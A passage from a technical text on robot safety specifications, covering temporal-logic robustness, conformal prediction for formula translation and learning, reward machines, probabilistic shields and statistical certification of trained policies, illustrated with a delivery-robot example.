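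The second weakness is that "and" takes the smaller of two margins, which may measure unrelated quantities. Suppose the engineers add a speed limit. Run A keeps margins of 0.1 m in distance and 0.3 m/s in speed, and run B keeps 0.4 m and 0.05 m/s. A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.05, so A looks better. In kilometres per hour, the speed margins are 1.08 and 0.18, so A still scores 0.1 but B scores 0.18. Changing the units reverses the ranking, although both runs satisfy the formula either way.

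Using metres throughout doesn't solve the problem. A robot that never leaves its starting place, 20 m from the dock, has a robustness of −19.8. A robot that hits a pedestrian and then docks has a robustness of −0.5, the lowest possible value for a collision, because a distance cannot be negative. The collision therefore counts as by far the milder violation. Engineers can divide each margin by a chosen scale without changing whether the specification is satisfied, but their choice determines how many metres short of the dock are as bad as a collision.

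In *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) remove part of this dependence. Their nonconformity score uses only the sign of the robustness and whether its size exceeds a margin computed from data. They prove that the score stays the same when the robustness is multiplied by a positive constant. This covers a change from metres to centimetres in a formula that contains only distances. It doesn't cover a change of speed units in a formula that also contains distances, because that rescales only part of the formula.

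### Requirements that a finite run can settle

In temporal logic, a safety requirement is one whose violations always occur within finite time and cannot be undone by anything that happens later. "Always stay 0.5 m from people", with no time limit, is a safety requirement because a single step at 0.4 m violates it permanently. A liveness requirement can never be violated in finite time, because any finite run could still continue into one that satisfies it. "Eventually reach the dock" is a liveness requirement because a robot that has wandered around for an hour might still dock.

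Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must never enter the conference room while the room is busy, must visit the break room at least once, and must visit two offices infinitely often. A finite recording can refute the conference-room requirement but cannot confirm it. It can confirm the break-room requirement but cannot refute it, since the robot might visit later. It can neither confirm nor refute the office requirement, because the robot could keep visiting both offices forever or stop after the recording ends.

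A deadline changes this, because after 60 seconds F[0,60](distance to dock ≤ 0.2) is either true or false and no later event can alter it. A 60-second recording therefore settles the delivery robot's whole formula and has one robustness value. Values from separate deliveries can be exchangeable, and when they are, the rank argument applies to them as it did to prediction errors.

When a specification has no deadline, finite runs give only one-sided evidence. If the robot docks within 60 seconds in at least 95 per cent of deliveries, it also docks eventually in at least 95 per cent. But for "always", the minimum over the first minute is only an upper limit on the minimum over all time. If each delivery has a 0.95 probability of being free of violations, and deliveries are independent, the probability of 100 in a row without a violation is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. In their survey, Lindemann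 and colleagues accept a finite horizon for this kind of work. This excludes properties such as long-run stability, but they consider the remaining range of practical requirements broad.

### Translating instructions into formulas

Experts write most safety-critical formulas by hand, and formalising some rules, such as those for traffic at an intersection, is a research project in itself. Non-experts who use robots, such as a hospital porter who needs something fetched, can't be expected to write LTL.

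*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to translate the instruction into a formula and conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help. The system builds the formula one symbol at a time, asking the primary model several times for each symbol. In one example, the instruction is "Pick up the red box and place it in storage", and the formula so far is "eventually (". The model gives five answers for the next symbol: "pick up red box" twice, "pick up red package", "pick up green bottle" and a malformed string. The system discards the malformed string and merges "pick up red package" with "pick up red box" because their meanings are close enough. Of the four remaining answers, "pick up red box" then has a frequency of 0.75 and "pick up green bottle" 0.25.

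These frequencies roughly measure confidence, and calibration uses them to set a threshold. For each calibration task, the researchers build the correct formula step by step and record how often each of two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, proposes the correct next symbol. The task's nonconformity score is 1 minus the lowest of these frequencies over all steps and both models. Steps within a task depend on each other, but each task has only one score, just as each trajectory had one score for its largest error. The threshold q is then taken from the ranked scores in the usual way.

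For a new instruction, the system keeps every symbol whose frequency is at least 1 − q. If only one symbol is left, it goes into the formula. If several are left, the system queries the second model and keeps only the symbols that appear on both lists. If several still remain, a person chooses one. If the correct symbol isn't among them, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

As long as every symbol so far is correct, the new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. A translation can therefore fail only if the correct symbol is missing from one of the sets, which happens with probability at most δ. By the theorem, the final formula is equivalent to the instruction with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a marginal probability for new tasks from the calibration distribution. The guarantee assumes that the person picks the correct symbol whenever it is offered,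 and it doesn't cover the robot's behaviour.

Sundarsingh and colleagues tested the method on delivery and transport instructions, using 200 tasks for calibration and 20 for testing, and repeated the experiment ten times for each target.

| Target | Correct formulas | Tasks needing a person | Correct on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.44% | 0% | 79.5% |
| 97% | 96.77% | 2.5% | 80.5% |
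| 99% | 99.24% | 4% | 84.5% |

With about 200 test tasks, the standard error at the 95 per cent target is about 1.5 percentage points, so 94.44 per cent is consistent with the theorem. Taking GPT-4o's most frequent answer at every step gave 87.4 per cent on a separate sample of 182 tasks. The method never asked a person for help at the 95 per cent target, so most of the improvement there presumably came from the second model. Without that model, the method still met its targets to within a percentage point, but it needed a person's help in 30 to 36.5 per cent of tasks.

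The last column shows the effect of distribution shift. The unfamiliar tasks involved communication, interaction with people and exploration, while the calibration data were still about deliveries. At the 99 per cent target, 15.5 per cent of translations failed, but the system requested human help in only 6 per cent of tasks, and it could not detect that its threshold was out of date.

Small errors in a formula can change its meaning. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o closed a bracket too early and produced F(monument ∧ photo) ∧ G monument. That formula requires the robot to be at the monument from the start. The correct formula is F(monument ∧ photo ∧ G monument).

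Some instructions have no single correct translation. One instruction in the data set told the robot to stay out of a certain region until it had reached a certain street, while delivering a pass from a house to an office. This could mean that the delivery may begin at any time, or only after the robot reaches the street. Sundarsingh and colleagues treated the first reading as correct. A user who meant the second would get the wrong formula, and the experiment would still count it as a success.

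The effect of a translation error also depends on how often the formula is used. Suppose translation succeeds for 95 per cent of instructions, and the robot satisfies whatever formula it gets in 95 per cent of runs. If every delivery has a new instruction, the probability that a delivery fails is at most 10 per cent. If one instruction governs thousands of deliveries, a wrong formula affects all of them, so for one instruction in twenty the robot may reliably do the wrong thing.

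### Learning formulas from recorded runs

A formula can also be learned from examples of good behaviour. In *Learning Temporal Logic Predicates from Data with Statistical Guarantees*, Soroka, Sinha and Lall (2024) search combinations of simple statements for a formula that describes a set of trajectories. Given a partial or noisy observation of a new trajectory, they then use conformalized quantile regression to predict an interval for the formula's robustness on that trajectory. This interval contains the true robustness with probability at least 1 − δ. Only an entirely positive interval supports the claim that the new trajectory satisfies the formula.

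They tested this on 1,600 simulated paths that each passed through region 3, 4 or 5 and avoided regions 1 and 2. With δ = 0.1, 10.1 per cent of robustness values fell outside their intervals, as intended. But a formula can have a valid interval and still be useless. Without a penalty for trivial formulas, 68 per cent of the learned formulas simplified to "true" or "false". The penalty removed these, but one of the formulas learned with it was

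(¬φ₁ ∨ φ₃ ∨ φ₄ ∨ φ₅) ∧ (¬φ₄ ∨ ¬φ₂),

where φᵢ means "eventually enters region i". A path that enters region 1 and then region 3 satisfies this formula, although every example avoided region 1. The search had only good examples, and nothing in them showed that entering region 1 was bad. It was also limited to the simple statements the researchers supplied. They point out that if nobody defines a statement for an illegal turn, no learned traffic rule can mention one.

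Li and colleagues learn a formula from examples of both success and failure, and use it as a classifier that predicts success when the robustness is positive. The conformal step then produces a set of labels, which may contain "success", "failure", both or neither, and guarantees that the set includes the true label with probability at least 1 − δ. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to put block A and then block B into a basket. Including the conformal step in training cut the misclassification rate from 5.4 to 2.2 per cent. The learned formula only requires block A to stay inside a box-shaped region during the second half of the run, and doesn't mention block B. That was enough to separate successes from failures in the data, but a robot given this formula as its specification could satisfy it while leaving block B on the table.

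A classifier that uses learned formulas can label a run correctly even when the formula for that task is wrong. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) learned one formula for each of twelve tabletop tasks. Its classifier picks the task whose expected pattern of satisfied and violated formulas best fits the run, so a run can violate its own task's formula and still get the correct label. The classifier labelled 89.5 per cent of test runs correctly, but only 70.8 per cent satisfied the formula for their own task. The formula for rotating an object contained a height limit just outside the range of the recorded runs. No test run of that task satisfied the formula, but 71 per cent of them were labelled correctly.

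Wang and colleagues calibrate a separate threshold for each task, as with the separate radii for rain and dry weather. This guarantees that, among runs of any given task, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − δ. They state that the guarantee concerns the label, not whether the run satisfies the formula. With a 90 per cent target, separate thresholds raised the lowest per-task coverage from 75 to 87 per cent and the average set size from 1.13 to 1.25 labels. The remaining shortfall is unsurprising, as there were only about 38 calibration runs per task.

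### When the formula holds and the intent fails

Suppose the delivery robot stops in the doorway of a fire exit for 40 seconds, and people who want to leave keep a metre away from it. The robot then drives off and docks at 58 seconds. This run satisfies the formula, and its "always" part has a robustness of 0.5, which is higher than the 0.2 of the ordinary delivery in the table. If the policy did this on every delivery, a certificate that it satisfies the formula 95 per cent of the time could still be correct, even though the robot blocked a fire exit each time.

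The engineers could add a rule against blocking the exit, such as G[0,50](in doorway → F[0,10] out of doorway). But a robot would still satisfy this rule if it waited in the doorway for ten seconds, pulled out for a moment and went back in. They could require it to stay out for 20 seconds, or ban it from the doorway altogether, though a ban may cut off its only route. Each fix covers only a case that somebody has thought of. Manganaris and colleagues give a similar example, "always periodically return to the charging station", which a robot can satisfy by never leaving the station. They suggest combining such a formula with a separate reward for useful work. The docking requirement in the delivery formula has a similar role, since without it the robot could satisfy the formula by staying away from everyone.

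Conversely, if a child runs up and touches the robot while it is standing still, the run violates the formula, even though most people would say the robot did nothing wrong.

More calibration data can't reveal either problem, because every score comes from the same formula. Somebody has to watch a sample of the recorded runs, including ones with high robustness, and judge whether the robot did what people wanted.

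## Making a learned policy obey a specification: rewards and shields

Engineers can use a formula to check a recorded run, but they need other methods to make the robot satisfy it. During training, they can turn the formula into a reward. While the robot is driving, they can use a shield, a component that blocks an action when the risk of violating the formula is too high.

### Rewarding a sequence of events

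Suppose the delivery robot must visit a reception desk, A, and then go to the dock, B. In LTL this is F(A ∧ F B). The reward in a Markov decision process depends only on the current state and action, and the state at the dock is the same whether or not the robot has been to the desk. If the engineers reward every arrival at the dock, the robot will learn to skip the desk. If they also reward being at the desk, it may stay there and keep collecting the reward. A policy based only on the robot's current position has a similar problem, because in the corridor between the two places it can't head for the desk at first and for the dock afterwards.

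The missing information is how much of the task the robot has completed, which a finite automaton can record. This is a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them according to which propositions are true at each step. Here it needs three:

| Automaton state | Meaning | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | Desk not yet visited | To q₁ when the robot is at the desk |
| q₁ | Desk visited, dock still to come | To q₂ when the robot is at the dock |
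| q₂ | Task complete | Stays in q₂ |

The engineers give the robot a reward of 1 when the automaton moves from q₁ to q₂, and no reward otherwise. If the robot passes through corridor, dock, corridor, desk, corridor and dock, the automaton goes through q₀, q₀, q₀, q₁, q₁ and q₂. The robot therefore gets no reward when it first reaches the dock, but gets 1 when it returns there after visiting the desk. To ban the robot from a staff room, the engineers would add a fourth state that the automaton can never leave and that gives no reward.

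The policy must then receive the automaton's state along with the robot's. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) describes the standard method, the product construction. Each state of the product is a pair (s, q) of a robot state and an automaton state. An action takes (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the same probability as it takes s to s′ if the automaton moves next to q′, and with probability zero otherwise. The reward now depends only on the current pair and the action, so ordinary algorithms such as PPO can use it. Training doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities, because a program can run the automaton alongside the robot. Without discounting, the expected total reward equals the probability of satisfying the formula.

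An automaton that outputs rewards is called a reward machine. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) point out that most learning algorithms treat the reward as a black box, even though someone had to program it. An algorithm with access to the machine can learn more from each step. For example, if the robot drives from the corridor to the dock while the machine is in q₀, it receives no reward, but the algorithm can compute that the same step in q₁ would have received a reward of 1, and train on both cases.

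With discounted rewards, the policy with the highest expected reward may not be the one most likely to satisfy the specification. With a discount factor γ, a robot that completes the task at step k receives a reward of γᵏ instead of 1. Suppose a short route takes 100 steps and succeeds in 90 per cent of runs, while a detour takes 200 steps and always succeeds. With γ = 0.99, the expected reward is 0.33 for the short route and 0.13 for the detour, so training favours the short route even though it fails in 10 per cent of runs. A factor above about 0.999 would reverse the order, but the right factor depends on transition probabilities that nobody knows in advance. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alur and colleagues showed in 2022 that no translation into discounted rewards preserves the best policies, or even nearly the best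 ones, in every environment.

### Robustness as a reward or a constraint

A reward of 1 at the end of an episode gives the policy little to learn from until it first succeeds by chance. Robustness gives more guidance, since a robot that stops 1 m short of the dock scores higher than one that stops 10 m short. Several groups have therefore used robustness as the reward.

But robustness also depends on the past. For the delivery robot's formula, adding three numbers to the state is enough: the time, the smallest margin to a person so far, and the best margin at the dock so far. Nested formulas need more. Scoring "whenever stopped, be moving again within 10 seconds" may require all the speeds from the last 10 seconds, which is 100 readings at ten per second. The usual remedy is to add past observations to the state, but this becomes unworkable for long time limits.

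Like a low average cost, a high average robustness can hide frequent violations. For the distance requirement alone, a policy that keeps a margin of 0.1 m in every run has an average robustness of 0.1. Another policy that keeps a margin of 1 m in 80 per cent of runs but comes 0.3 m too close in the rest has an average of 0.74. Training on average robustness would select the second policy, even though it violates the requirement in one run out of five.

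Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the task reward and use the STL formula as a constraint, with a penalty weight that adjusts during training. Engineers supply only a template, such as "always stay at least c metres from the obstacle", and a few runs labelled safe or unsafe. The method alternates between estimating c from the labelled runs and training a policy under the resulting formula, while a person labels the new runs. In their simulations, the policies performed about as well as policies trained with the true limits. The method requires someone who can recognise an unsafe run, and the final policy still needs a separate check.

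### Reward machines with timers

An ordinary automaton has no clock, so it handles time limits only by counting steps. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, August 2026) extends reward machines to STL. The extended machine starts a timer whenever an event requires the robot to respond within a time limit, and the policy receives the list of timers as part of its state.

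In the worked example, the robot must eventually reach a target zone between positions 3 and 5, and must return within one time unit whenever it leaves. The machine spreads a total weight of 1 over its states, and the reward at each step is 0.1 times the weight in accepting states, where the robot currently has no unmet requirement. To reward the robot for keeping a margin, the predicate for being in the zone is partly true near the edge. It is 50 per cent true on the edge, 60 per cent true 0.1 inside it, and fully true from 0.5 inside.

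| Position | Time since last reading | Effect | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.7 | The policy commits to the zone from the next reading on | 0.10 |
| 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 of the weight counts as outside, and half of that goes to a first timer | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.9 | Half of the main weight of 0.8 counts as outside, and 0.2 goes to a second timer; half of the first timer's weight counts as back in time | 0.07 |
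| 3.8 | 0.3 | The second timer is at 0.3, so its 0.2 is back in time; the first is at 1.2, so its last 0.1 is lost for good | 0.09 |

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability 1. This result implies little about a policy with a lower expected return. When a formula joins two requirements with "and", the machine splits the weight between them. A policy that always meets one requirement and always violates the other can therefore earn about half the maximum return without ever satisfying the formula.

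They tested the method with PPO on five simulated systems, from a pole balanced on a cart to a robotic hand. In each, the formula concerned a single position x. The easier task was to reach x > 3 and then x < −3 without leaving the interval from −6 to 6. The harder task also required the robot to return to the interval from −2 to 2 within 30 steps of each visit to a target. The comparison policies received robustness as their reward and had either the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x or a recurrent network, which learns what to remember. Every method was trained for 400,000 steps, with five random seeds.

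On the easier task, the reward machines quickly reached a 100 per cent satisfaction rate and did better than the alternatives on every system except one robot arm, where some alternatives were competitive. On the harder task, the alternatives did much worse than before, while the reward machines reached optimal or nearly optimal rates. A version without partial truth satisfied the formulas about as often, but usually by smaller margins.

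These results support the use of explicit timers, but the comparison changed the reward and the memory together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. The experiments also used the same discount factor in every state, whereas the theory requires a different factor in accepting states than in other states. The list could hold 50 timers, and the machine discards any beyond that, along with their share of the reward. A 10-second limit could require about 100 timers at ten readings a second.

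### What learning can guarantee

All these methods search for a policy with a high expected reward, and none bounds violations. Training may converge to a poor policy. Even the best possible policy may satisfy the formula in only 70 per cent of runs in a difficult enough environment.

The standard guarantee that training gets close to the best achievable satisfaction probability is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". For any tolerances ε and β, it requires the algorithm to produce, with probability at least 1 − β, a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best. The algorithm must do so in every environment with finitely many states and actions, using a number of training steps that grows at most polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/β.

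Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that this is possible only for formulas that can always be settled within a fixed number of steps. Their argument uses a pair of environments, pictured here as a room with two doors. One door leads to the dock and the other to a yard with no way back, and the robot doesn't know which is which. Each time it tries a door, the door opens with a small probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The formula is "eventually reach the dock". The robot satisfies it with probability 1 if it always tries the door to the dock, and never if it always tries the other.

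Until a door opens, the robot has learned nothing about which is which, and it can only guess. The probability that no door has opened after N attempts is (1 − p)ᴺ, and a guess is wrong half the time, so a guarantee with failure probability β requires

N ≥ ln(2β)/ln(1 − p).

For β = 0.05, this comes to 230 attempts if p is 0.01, about 23,000 if p is 0.0001, and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown, no number of attempts is enough for every p. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every LTL formula that has no fixed horizon, including "never enter the yard". They also ran several published learning algorithms on the two-door problem, and the number of samples needed rose as p fell.

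A deadline removes the difficulty. Suppose the robot has 600 attempts and p is one in a million. Even the right door then opens in only 0.06 per cent of runs, so choosing the wrong one lowers the chance of success by at most 0.06 percentage points. If p is large enough for the choice to matter, the robot will soon see a door open. The delivery robot's formula has a 60-second limit, so it is learnable under the theorem. That result is of limited practical use, because the number of training steps grows with the number of states, and the grid for the robot and one pedestrian had 10¹⁶ cells.

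*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) shows more generally that an objective is learnable if a long enough initial part of any run determines its value to within any chosen tolerance. Discounted reward meets this condition because later steps count for almost nothing. However, discounting can also change which policy is best, as with the detour.

For formulas without a deadline, researchers have obtained guarantees by assuming some knowledge of the environment. Perez and colleagues assume a known recurrence time, which is roughly how long a run takes to settle into its long-term pattern. Their algorithm assumes that rarely tried actions lead to success, so the policy tries them. After enough trials, it uses the observed frequencies instead. With high probability, the final policy is within 6ε of the best.

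If engineers know only the smallest nonzero transition probability, they can still bound the recurrence time, but the bound can be very large. For ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, Perez and colleagues' formula gives a bound of more than 700 billion steps.

*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) also assumes a known lower limit on the transition probabilities, and it bounds performance during learning. Regret is the shortfall in satisfaction probability compared with the best policy, summed over all training episodes. It grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero, although individual policies can still be poor even late in training.

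Palasamudram and colleagues give an algorithm that does not require the smallest transition probability to be known. At stage k, it sets its estimate of that probability to 1/2ᵏ. If the true value is 0.001, the estimate is low enough from stage 10 onwards, and each of those stages has a PAC guarantee. The tolerances also halve at each stage, and they prove that, with probability 1, the algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies. This is compatible with the impossibility result because nobody can tell from the data when that point has come, so an engineer who stops after any given stage has no guarantee for the resulting policy.

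### Building a shield from a model

A shield works regardless of how well the policy was trained. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They computed a shield automatically from a temporal-logic formula and a simplified model of the environment, and used it to block actions that would violate the formula. Later work added probabilities, because few actions near people are entirely free of risk.

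*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) defines such a shield for a model with finitely many states, some of them unsafe. The calculation starts from Vₙ(s), the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps from state s.

1. For every unsafe state, set the risk to 1 at all horizons. For every other state, set V₀(s) = 0.
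2. For k = 1, 2, …, n, set Vₖ(s) for each safe state to the smallest value, over all actions a, of Σ P(s, a, s′) Vₖ₋₁(s′), where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′.
3. Give each action in each state the risk σ(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) Vₙ(s′).
4. Allow the action if σ(s, a) ≤ λ, where λ is the engineers' chosen risk limit.

In an invented example, the delivery robot looks one step ahead (n = 1). Its path is either clear or has a person nearby, and being closer than 0.5 m to a person is unsafe. When a person is nearby, the safest action is to go slowly, which has a 0.01 probability of bringing the robot too close at the next step, so V₁ is 0.01. When the path is clear, V₁ is 0.

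| Situation | Action | Probabilities at the next step | Risk σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Fast | Clear 0.80, person nearby 0.20 | 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002 |
| Clear | Slow | Clear 0.95, person nearby 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 |
| Person nearby | Fast | Clear 0.95, too close 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Person nearby | Slow | Clear 0.59, person nearby 0.40, too close 0.01 | 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.014 |

With λ = 0.02, the robot may go fast when the way is clear but must go slowly near a person. The policy can choose any allowed action.

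### From one step to the whole run

Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound for a robot that always knows its exact state. Over n′ steps, whatever the policy chooses among the allowed actions, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ′.

The theorem assumes that the shield allows at least one action in the starting state and that the robot never reaches a safe state in which the shield allows no action. An allowed action has a risk of at most λ, which includes the risk that the next state is unsafe, so the robot gets through each step safely with probability at least 1 − λ. By the second assumption, it then has another allowed action, and the argument repeats n′ times.

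A limit that seems strict for one action can be weak over a whole delivery. With λ = 0.001 and 600 steps, the bound is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.45. To lower it to 5 per cent, the engineers need a λ of about 0.000085, or one in 11,700, which is close to the one in 12,000 they got by dividing 5 per cent among the steps.

The bound doesn't depend on the lookahead n because σ is the risk if the robot behaves as safely as possible after the current action, and the policy need not do that. Scarbro and colleagues give an example in which the bound is exact. The robot can take a safe action or one with risk λ. The shield always allows the risky action, since the robot could take the safe one afterwards, and a policy that keeps choosing the risky action reaches an unsafe state with probability 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ′. In a particular environment, a longer lookahead may still help by revealing more distant dangers.

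The invented example has the same weakness. With λ = 0.02, a policy that goes fast whenever the way is clear has about a 78 per cent chance of getting too close to someone within 600 steps, compared with about 37 per cent for a policy that always goes slowly. The shield allows both policies, and no choice of λ can lower the risk below 37 per cent while the robot keeps driving, because the model contains no safer action.

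The bound covers only unsafe states, not whether the robot docks in time. Engineers could include the deadline by adding elapsed time to the state and counting "60 seconds have passed without docking" as unsafe, but this would make the model hundreds of times larger. The bound also requires exact knowledge of the state. For robots that must estimate their state from images, Scarbro and colleagues apply the shield to conformal sets of possible states, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

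### When the shield allows nothing

If the engineers lower λ to 0.001 in the example, the shield still allows slow driving when the way is clear. With a person nearby, the robot is in a stuck state, where the shield allows no action, because even driving slowly has a risk of 0.014. A person appears with probability 0.05 at each step, so the robot gets stuck after 20 steps on average, which is two seconds of driving. The theorem's second premise then fails, so the bound no longer applies.

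Earlier probabilistic shields avoided stuck states by judging each action relative to the safest one available in the same state, so they always allowed at least one action. But the safest action may be very dangerous, so these shields give no bound for the whole run. Scarbro and colleagues use the same absolute limit in every state, which makes the theorem possible but also allows stuck states. They show that no general limit exists on how often stuck states occur, and construct an environment in which a shielded robot is almost certain to get stuck after a single step.

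One proposal is for a stuck robot to stop or hand over to a person, and for engineers to measure how often this happens before deployment. Stopping is often reasonable on a pavement but may be the most dangerous option on a pedestrian crossing. If the robot can stop, the model should include stopping as an action with its own risk, so that the shield can compare it with the other actions.

### Where the model comes from

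Computing a shield requires a model of the transition probabilities, at least for the part of the environment that affects safety. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) attributes the limited use of shields to the expertise and effort that such a model requires. The paper's Python library computes shields inside standard training software, but the user still has to supply the model.

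For pedestrians, the probabilities have to come from data, and an error in them carries over to the bound. If the estimated risk of an action is 0.001 but the true risk is 0.002, the bound for 600 steps should be 0.70 instead of 0.45. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities while the robot learns and periodically recomputes the shield. However, the robot has to try an action to find out how risky it is, and a cautious shield would block the attempt.

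Other methods replace the model with a critic, a network that learns to predict risk from experience. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to estimate the probability that a course of action lasting many steps will finish safely. In a simulated city, this made training considerably safer than checking one step at a time, with similar task performance. *ProSh* (2025) proves a safety guarantee for a shield based on a learned critic, but only for environments without randomness, and the guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. Engineers who use a critic again depend on a learned component that needs checking.

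### Combining the two

| | Reward from the formula | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | The truth or margin of each predicate at every step, and many training runs | Transition probabilities for the safety-relevant part of the world, and the current state |
| What it can handle | Goals as well as dangers | Mainly dangers |
| What it promises | A policy with high expected reward, with no bound on violations | A bound on the risk over the run, if the model is right and the robot never gets stuck |
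| When it acts | During training | At every step, in training or in use |

Engineers can combine a reward machine, which teaches the robot to visit the desk and then the dock, with a shield, which keeps it away from people while it learns. The shield can also speed up learning because the policy spends fewer runs on actions that end badly. Alshiekh and colleagues found that learning performance improved in most of their experiments. But the shield may block the best route to the goal. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this problem when the safety-relevant probabilities are known. It adds safety information to the state, just as the product construction adds the automaton, and proves that the best policy in this larger model is also the best of all safe policies.

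Scarbro and colleagues mention that engineers may discard the shield after training. This saves computation, but the bound no longer holds. A policy trained entirely behind a shield has never experienced the consequences of the blocked actions, so it has had no reason to learn to avoid them unless the reward penalised attempting them.

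## Certifying and monitoring a trained policy

If training gives no bound on a policy's violations, testing can still provide one. Engineers freeze the policy's coefficients and treat the whole robot as a black box that produces rollouts.

### A certificate from test runs

The engineers run the frozen policy K times in the conditions it will meet in use and compute the robustness of each run. None of these runs may have been used in training. A nonconformity score must be larger for worse runs, so they use the negative of the robustness as the score. With K = 199 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 190th smallest score, since ⌈200 × 0.95⌉ = 190. Its negative is the 10th smallest robustness, which is the lower bound. By the rank argument, the robustness of the next delivery falls below this bound with probability 10/200, or 5 per cent.

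Suppose the ten lowest of the 199 values are

−0.31, −0.12, −0.04, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11

The bound is then 0.11, even though three deliveries violated the formula.

In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues apply this method to a network that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The formula requires the pole to stay within 0.2 radians of upright and the cart within 4.5 units of the centre for 228 steps. They repeated the calibration 500 times with 100, 300 and 500 runs, and the lower bound on robustness averaged 0.113 for each. Robustness here is the smaller of the pole's and the cart's margins, so a run that meets a bound of 0.113 keeps the pole within 0.087 radians, or about 5 degrees, of upright. New runs met their bounds in 95.0 to 95.6 per cent of repetitions.

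### What a positive bound proves

The bound's 95 per cent guarantee is marginal coverage, an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. A positive bound therefore does not show that this policy satisfies its formula with probability 95 per cent.

Suppose a policy violates its formula in 6 per cent of deliveries. The 10th smallest robustness is positive whenever at most nine of the 199 runs are violations, which happens in 24 per cent of calibration sets. In each of those cases, it would be wrong to conclude that the policy's violation rate is at most 5 per cent. The bound is positive 46 per cent of the time if the true rate is only just above 5 per cent, and 0.4 per cent of the time if it is 10 per cent, so these mistakes mostly involve policies that narrowly exceed the 5 per cent limit. Testing several policies and selecting one with a positive bound makes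 a mistake much more likely. A team that tests ten policies, each with a 6 per cent violation rate, on separate sets of runs has a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one with a positive bound.

The calibration-conditional version supports a claim about the particular policy being tested. With 199 runs, the engineers use the 5th smallest robustness instead of the 10th. A policy that violates its formula in more than 5 per cent of deliveries then gets a positive bound in at most 2.7 per cent of calibration sets. In the example, the 5th smallest value is 0.03, so the engineers can state with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of deliveries will satisfy the formula. The confidence level describes how rarely the test passes a bad policy. This differs from the probability that this policy is good, which also depends on the share of bad policies among those tested. A team with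 several candidates should pick one before testing it on fresh runs.

Lindemann and colleagues conclude that the cart and pole satisfy their formula with at least 95 per cent confidence. This conclusion is well supported, but only because they used 500 calibration sets. An engineer with a single set and a marginal bound could not conclude this.

### Counting successes instead

Engineers who only want to know how often the policy satisfies the formula can count the successful runs and ignore the margins. The Clopper–Pearson method turns this count into a lower bound on the satisfaction probability at a chosen confidence level. If all n runs succeed, the 95 per cent bound exceeds q once qⁿ drops below 0.05. This takes 59 runs for q = 0.95 and 2,995 for q = 0.999. At one delivery every ten minutes, 2,995 deliveries take about three weeks. A single violation raises the number needed for q = 0.999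 to about 4,700.

The 5th smallest of 199 robustness values is positive exactly when at most four runs violate the specification, so the conformal test just counts violations and provides no extra evidence about how often the policy succeeds. In the example, Clopper–Pearson makes slightly better use of the data, since three violations in 199 runs imply a satisfaction probability of at least 96.1 per cent.

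The conformal bound adds a margin. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 95 per cent of deliveries have a robustness of 0.03 or more, so they would still satisfy the formula if every measured distance were wrong by up to 3 cm. The bound doesn't limit how bad the remaining deliveries are. It would have been the same if the worst run in the list had been a collision, with a robustness of −0.5.

### Verifying before and after training

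A certificate applies to one frozen policy, so further training invalidates it. Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, avoid this problem by verifying a range of behaviour before training within it. Their wheeled robot must reach a goal while a moving obstacle crosses its path. Whenever the robot and obstacle are on course to come within 0.4 m of each other in the next second, the temporal logic formula requires the robot to turn away to a prescribed side.

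One experiment starts with a hand-built controller and adds random errors to its commands, up to 0.002 m/s in speed and 0.01 rad/s in turning rate. All 50 test runs satisfied the formula. Since 0.95⁵⁰ is 0.077, this shows a satisfaction probability of at least 95 per cent with 92.3 per cent confidence. PPO then trains a policy that replaces the random errors with chosen corrections of at most the same size, with a reward for approaching the goal faster. The trained policy also satisfied the formula in all 50 of its own test runs.

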